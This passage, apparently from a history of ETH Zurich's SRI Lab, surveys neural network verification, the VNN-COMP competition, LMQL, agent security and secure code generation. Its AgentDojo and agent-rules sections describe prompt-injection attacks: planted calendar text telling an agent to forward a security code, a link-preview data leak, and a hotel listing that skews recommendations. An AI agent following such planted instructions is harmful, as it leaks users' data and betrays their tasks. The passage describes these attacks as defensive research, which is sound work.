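and let the network answer B when g(x) is above 1 − c. This classifier is robust for every r below 1. Near 0, however, intervals treat the two ReLUs as if both could be large at once, and bound their sum by 2(r − c) when r is above c. The proof therefore works only up to r = (1 + c)/2. That is 0.5 for c = 0, 0.9 for c = 0.8 and 0.99 for c = 0.98.

For any fixed radius below 1, the proof works with some choice of c, but no single c makes it work for every radius below 1. In the first theorem, the network can depend on the required accuracy, whereas in the second, the network is fixed before the condition is chosen.

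The 2021 paper also has a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof. This limit does not apply to deeper networks. Neither theorem explains the stall at 8/255, because neither covers whether gradient descent can find a good network or how large that network must be.

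### MN-BaB: fewer cases to check

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. In 2022, Ferrari, Müller, Jovanović and Vechev built a more precise verifier, MN-BaB (multi-neuron branch and bound), which combines the joint constraints of kPoly and PRIMA with systematic splitting into cases.

The earlier example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], shows the benefit. Suppose the task is to prove that y is at most 2.5. DeepPoly's upper bound of 3 is too loose to prove this, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

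- If the sum is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the bound falls to 2, which finishes that case.
- If it is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both of the resulting cases have a bound of 2.

This proof has three final cases. The joint constraint gives a bound of 2 from the start, without any splitting. Because k undecided ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases, avoiding even a few splits can save a lot of computation. Computing the joint constraints takes time too, so using them is faster overall only if they remove enough cases.

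MN-BaB propagates linear bounds backward through the network on a GPU and computes the joint constraints on a CPU, according to the team's entry in Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. MN-BaB is complete for ReLU networks, and the team chose its mode of operation by hand for each type of problem.

### The competition

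VNN-COMP began in 2020 as a friendly event with eight teams. Each team used its own hardware, and there was no winner. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, describe how the rules developed.

In 2021, α,β-CROWN came first and VeriNet, from Imperial College London, came second. Third place went to either ERAN or Oxford's OVAL, depending on how the scoring treated contradictory results and start-up time. The organisers settled contradictions between tools by majority vote and subtracted each tool's start-up time.

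MN-BaB came second of eleven in 2022, again behind α,β-CROWN. Müller also helped organise the competition, and the SRI Lab paid for the teams' test runs on the rented machines. This mix of roles was awkward but not unusual in such a small field. Stanley Bak and Christopher Brix, who were also organisers, entered tools too. As safeguards, teams had to finalise their settings before seeing the final test cases, and a tool that reported a counterexample had to produce it.

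Brix and colleagues write that the top two tools of 2022 both used extra constraints of a kind ERAN had first introduced. Müller co-wrote both this review and the PRIMA paper it cites, so it isn't an independent judgement. The claim is clearly right about MN-BaB, which uses PRIMA's constraints directly. It is weaker for α,β-CROWN, whose extra constraints came from an optimisation solver and a method its own team had developed. Both tools add constraints involving several neurons, but that similarity doesn't show that one copied the other.

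The review also found that few or none of the tools protected against rounding errors, although DeepZ and DeepPoly had done so years earlier. Many teams had apparently accepted this risk to soundness in exchange for speed.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2025 and lists no ETH entry in its table of tools. The same was true in 2026. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois leads the tool's development, and neither Zhang nor the student lead, Xiangru Zhong, trained at the SRI Lab.

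Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Building a competitive verifier no longer takes a research group several years, at least when the ideas are already public.

Some of those ideas still come from the SRI Lab. The entry for Bright, a University of Kent tool that came seventh, cites DeepPoly as one of three sources for the tool's bounds. A set of test problems on neural networks in databases and video streaming is based on a paper Singh co-wrote. Ladner and colleagues also cite Müller's competition reports and a method for certifying transformers by Bonaert, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev. PyRAT, which came third, uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes, as AI2 did, but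 its entry cites no ETH work.

Kaulen, of RWTH Aachen University, proposed the benchmark "challenging_certified_training_2026" and trained its six networks with MTL-IBP and his own library, CTRAIN. The benchmark's connection to ETH is indirect, in that Kaulen and colleagues describe the MTL-IBP loss as conceptually similar to SABR's.

That benchmark also shows how verification limits progress in training. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, it proved 60.28% of images robust at 2/255 and ran out of time on another 14.33%, so the true robust share could be almost 75%. He then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition, and the best tool solved 38.

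### The size of networks that tools can verify

Verification works best on small networks with precise requirements. One long-standing benchmark has 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set in training). Early verifiers took days on some of its 186 problems and never finished others. In 2026, three tools solved them all, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

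The largest network in the competition had 855,600 parameters in 2020 and 138 million in 2022. The 2022 network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, was still the largest in 2026. Some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers.

OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over two million times as many as either vision transformer. Leading developers now rarely publish the sizes of their models. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to close the gap, because the number of cases in branch and bound grows so quickly.

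One 2026 benchmark, safeNLP, deals with chatbot safety. It includes checking whether a classifier still recognises that a user is asking if they are talking to a machine when the question is reworded. But the verified network has only about 4,000 parameters and reads 30 numbers that represent the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the separate language model that turns the sentence into numbers.

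## Fischer, Balunović, He and Tsankov: securing agents, code and deployed models

Marc Fischer, Mislav Balunović, Jingxuan He and Petar Tsankov worked on systems built around language models, which are far too large for the verifiers. Some of their tools still give guarantees about what a model may write or what an agent may do, but not about the values inside the network. The others measure how often a system fails, or make failures rarer without ruling them out.

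### LMQL: rules for what a model writes

Fischer started in certified robustness, where he co-authored SABR and wrote a thesis on statistical certification. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) introduced LMQL, a query language for language models, in *Prompting Is Programming*. A user writes a prompt with named gaps for the model to fill and sets conditions on each gap, such as a word limit or a list of permitted answers.

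A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Before each choice, LMQL sets to zero the probability of any token that would certainly break a condition, then rescales the rest. If the only permitted answer is "Stephen Hawking" and the model has written "Steph", the next token must match the start of "en Hawking", such as "en".

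Some conditions are harder to judge halfway through a text, so LMQL tracks whether each quantity is final, can still change, can only grow or can only shrink. The number of words in a gap can only grow, so if the limit is "fewer than 20", LMQL can reject a text as soon as it reaches 20 words. If a text is still below a minimum length, LMQL lets the model continue, because the text may yet reach it.

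The team proved a theorem about this filter. Let T be the set of next tokens from which a valid text can still follow, and M the set that LMQL permits. Then

T ⊆ M,

so LMQL never removes a token that the model might need. M can be too large, in which case the model may reach a dead end and LMQL has to backtrack. Interval analysis makes the same trade of precision for speed.

A finished text meets the user's conditions, but it may still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a painter sells eight pictures at $60 and four at $30, then sells twice as much the next month. LMQL required a whole number as the answer, and a model with six billion parameters gave 480 instead of the correct 1,200.

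LMQL also saved money, because it checks conditions as the model generates text and doesn't have to stop and restart it. On a task of picking the odd word out, it cut billable tokens by 27%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 33.3% to 34.5%. The largest saving, 85%, came from a single arithmetic problem. LMQL needs access to the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's commercial interface limited.

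### AgentDojo: measuring prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. Its main security problem is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent reads to make the agent follow them. This can work because the model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

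*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich built it with Balunović, Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings with invented data and gives the agent working tools in each. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal, for a total of 629 security cases.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
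|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For example, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while text planted in the calendar tells the agent to forward a security code. Ordinary code then inspects the mailbox, calendar or bank account to determine what the agent did. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, but planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

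AgentDojo reports three figures:

- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task under attack, with no harmful side effects
- the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal succeeds

An agent that refused every request would score perfectly on the third measure and zero on the first two, so a defence has to do well on all three.

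In the first results, which are now outdated, a generic planted message achieved the attacker's goal in 45% to 48% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o, depending on what the attacker knew about the user and the model. The success rate was 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. Attacks never achieved one travel goal that required two unrelated actions. The paper's introduction gives a success rate below 25% against the best agents, which doesn't match the GPT-4o results. The team later revised the paper and may not have updated the introduction.

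More capable models were often easier to attack, since a weak agent may accept the attacker's instructions but fail to carry them out.

In the most effective defence, the model chose the tools it needed for the task before reading any outside data, and lost access to the rest. An agent summarising email could then read messages but not send them. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

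Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence can easily beat a fixed set of attacks and then fail against an attacker who adapts to it, so they made it easy to add new attacks and defences to AgentDojo. Researchers still used AgentDojo in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version with over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, to test a guard model that checks an agent's actions before they run. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignored every instruction in its data would do badly.

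### Rules that an agent cannot break

AgentDojo can show that a defence fails, but a good score doesn't prove that the defence will stop untried attacks. In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) aimed for a guarantee closer to a proof. Their system records everything the agent does and checks each proposed action against written rules before the action runs, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

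The rule below, in the system's own language, forbids sending email after reading a web page:

```
raise "Email after outside text" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out.tool is tool:read_webpage
    call is tool:send_email
```

The arrow means "comes before". The checker tests every pair of positions i < j in the agent's record t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and the rule applies if tᵢ is the text of a web page and tⱼ is an attempt to send an email. If a user asks the agent to read a page and email a summary to a colleague, the agent can open the page and write the summary, but the checker blocks the email.

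The checker guarantees that the agent will never complete a sequence of actions that the rules forbid, provided every action passes through it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the page's text, so no wording on the page can get around it.

The rule would have blocked that email even if the page were harmless, because the checker checks only whether the page came first, not whether it influenced the email. A verifier can similarly return "unknown" for a robust image, but here the user loses a useful action. Narrower rules cause fewer such refusals but leave more gaps.

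Balunović and colleagues illustrate a narrower rule with a flaw they found in two widely used agent systems. An agent that summarised a customer feedback document and sent the summary only to its own user could still leak the document, because the messaging program automatically opened links in the message to preview them. Their rule blocks messages with link previews after the agent has read a document, but the agent can still send the summary with previews turned off. The providers fixed the flaw after the team reported it.

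The guarantee doesn't cover whether the rule itself is right, and one of the paper's own examples shows how easily a rule can go wrong. The text describes a rule against sending email after reading a document with personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. But the printed code raises an error when the recipient *is* the owner, so a checker enforcing it would block the emails the text allows and let the others through.

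Some rules also rely on fallible parts, such as a classifier that looks for personal information. If the classifier misses a home address, the checker won't block it. Other attacks need no forbidden action. AgentDojo gives the example of a hotel listing that gets an agent to recommend that hotel. The agent does the task its user asked for, but gives a bad answer.

The evidence for the system is a few case studies. The team didn't measure how many attacks a realistic set of rules would stop, or how much legitimate work it would block. The system uses information-flow analysis, which programmers were using long before AI agents existed to check whether private data can reach a public output. Costa, Köpf and colleagues also apply it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), with a formal model of what an agent can do and how secure it is. Both groups could draw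 on the same older research, so the similarity is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

### Making AI-written code safer

Jingxuan He worked on the security of code written by language models. In SVEN (2023), Jingxuan He and Vechev left the model's weights unchanged and trained a short series of extra vectors that steer it towards secure code. They trained these vectors on real programs before and after a security fix, concentrating on the parts that had changed. In their tests with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. SafeCoder (2024) added similar examples to the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

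Both methods make secure code more likely but don't guarantee it. Type-constrained generation, which Jingxuan He and colleagues published in 2025, guarantees only that a program's types are consistent. Like LMQL, it excludes tokens as the model writes, in this case those that cannot lead to such a program. For instance, the model cannot pass a number to a function that accepts only text. The method cut compilation errors by more than half. But a program with correct types can still be insecure, for example by letting any visitor read another customer's orders.

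Finding flaws of that kind requires attacking the finished program. Vero, Mündler and colleagues, including the SRI Lab graduates Jingxuan He, Veselin Raychev and Maximilian Baader, did this in the benchmark *BaxBench* (2025). Each model gets descriptions of 28 web applications and must write the server side of each in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark first tests whether the application works, then runs real attacks against it. In early 2025, the best model produced an application that was both correct and secure in about 35% of tasks.

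Models have since become much better at writing working applications. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a working application in 69.8% of tasks and GPT-5 in 67.1%, according to Wizwand's leaderboard page *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench*. Those figures don't measure security, so they cannot be compared with the 35%.

Results from a different benchmark suggest that security improved more slowly. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best functional score in April 2026 was 84.9% and the best security score was 24%, both from the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5. The same model in another tool, Codex, scored 62.6% and 22.4%, so the choice of tool affected whether the code worked much more than whether it was secure. Endor Labs sells security products and has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Newer models have come out since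 these results.

After moving to Berkeley, Jingxuan He also worked on tests of how well agents find flaws in existing software. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the project's code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time. The work also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete fixes, which is better evidence of practical value than the success rate.

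That 20% soon went out of date. Third-party notes on Anthropic's model report, also titled *CyberGym*, list scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The research group Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which could hide real differences between the models.

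A high CyberGym score is good news for defenders only if they can repair flaws as fast as attackers can find them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026), which Jingxuan He again co-authored, therefore extends the test by requiring an agent to discover a flaw, demonstrate it and write the repair. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### COMPL-AI: turning a law into tests

Tsankov's company, LatticeFlow AI, worked on the broader question of how to check a model against the law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that build or use AI, but often in general terms, such as an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. With ETH Zurich and INSAIT, the company built COMPL-AI, a public set of tests based on the Act. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, including Tsankov, Balunović and Pavol Bielik, describe it in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024).

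The team started from six principles in the Act and collected the legal duties under each. They turned the duties into technical requirements, then looked for existing benchmarks that measure them. Every test gives a score from 0 to 1. The first evaluation covered 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

| Duty in the Act | Test | Scores in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | 74 yes-or-no questions, some misleading, about whether the model is human | 0.36 to 1 |
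| Avoid discrimination | Whether judgements and recommendations change with a person's sex or other group | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | Look for a built-in watermark | 0 for every model |
| Protect personal data | Try to draw out memorised personal details | 1 for every model |
| Explain outputs | No adequate test exists | – |

The perfect privacy scores are weak evidence that the models keep personal details private. The testers didn't have the training data, so they had to guess whose details a model might have memorised. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test largely ineffective. Robustness also has a weaker meaning here than in the lab's earlier work. COMPL-AI changes the spelling, dialect or wording of questions and measures how the answers change, but it proves nothing about wordings outside the test.

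GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and the smallest models scored 0.72. Smaller models were generally less robust, and all 12 models did poorly on fairness. The team concluded that none of them fully complied with the Act.

Passing benchmarks is not the same as obeying the law. COMPL-AI averages its results, so GPT-4 Turbo could come first despite scoring zero for marking its text, but a company cannot make up for breaking one legal duty by doing well on another. Many duties also concern documents, human supervision or the product around the model, which a test of the model alone cannot check. The team found no technical requirement on the model for the principle of human oversight.

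Guldimann and colleagues largely accepted the objection. They said COMPL-AI was not an official audit tool, and that nobody could turn its scores into a verdict on compliance until regulators set concrete standards. They offered it as a first step towards such standards and hoped it would help with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Their conclusion that no model complied rests mainly on missing information about training and training data, and on the lack of watermarks, rather than on low average scores. A missing requirement can be enough to show that a model falls short, even though a high score can't prove that it complies. The conclusion was still early, since none of the Act's duties had taken effect when the paper came out in October 2024.

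LatticeFlow AI sells compliance assessments, so its account of COMPL-AI's importance is weak evidence that others use it. In December 2024, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, a paper by outside researchers, described the framework's method and repeated the finding that no model fully complied. The paper is evidence of academic attention, but not of use by regulators or model developers.
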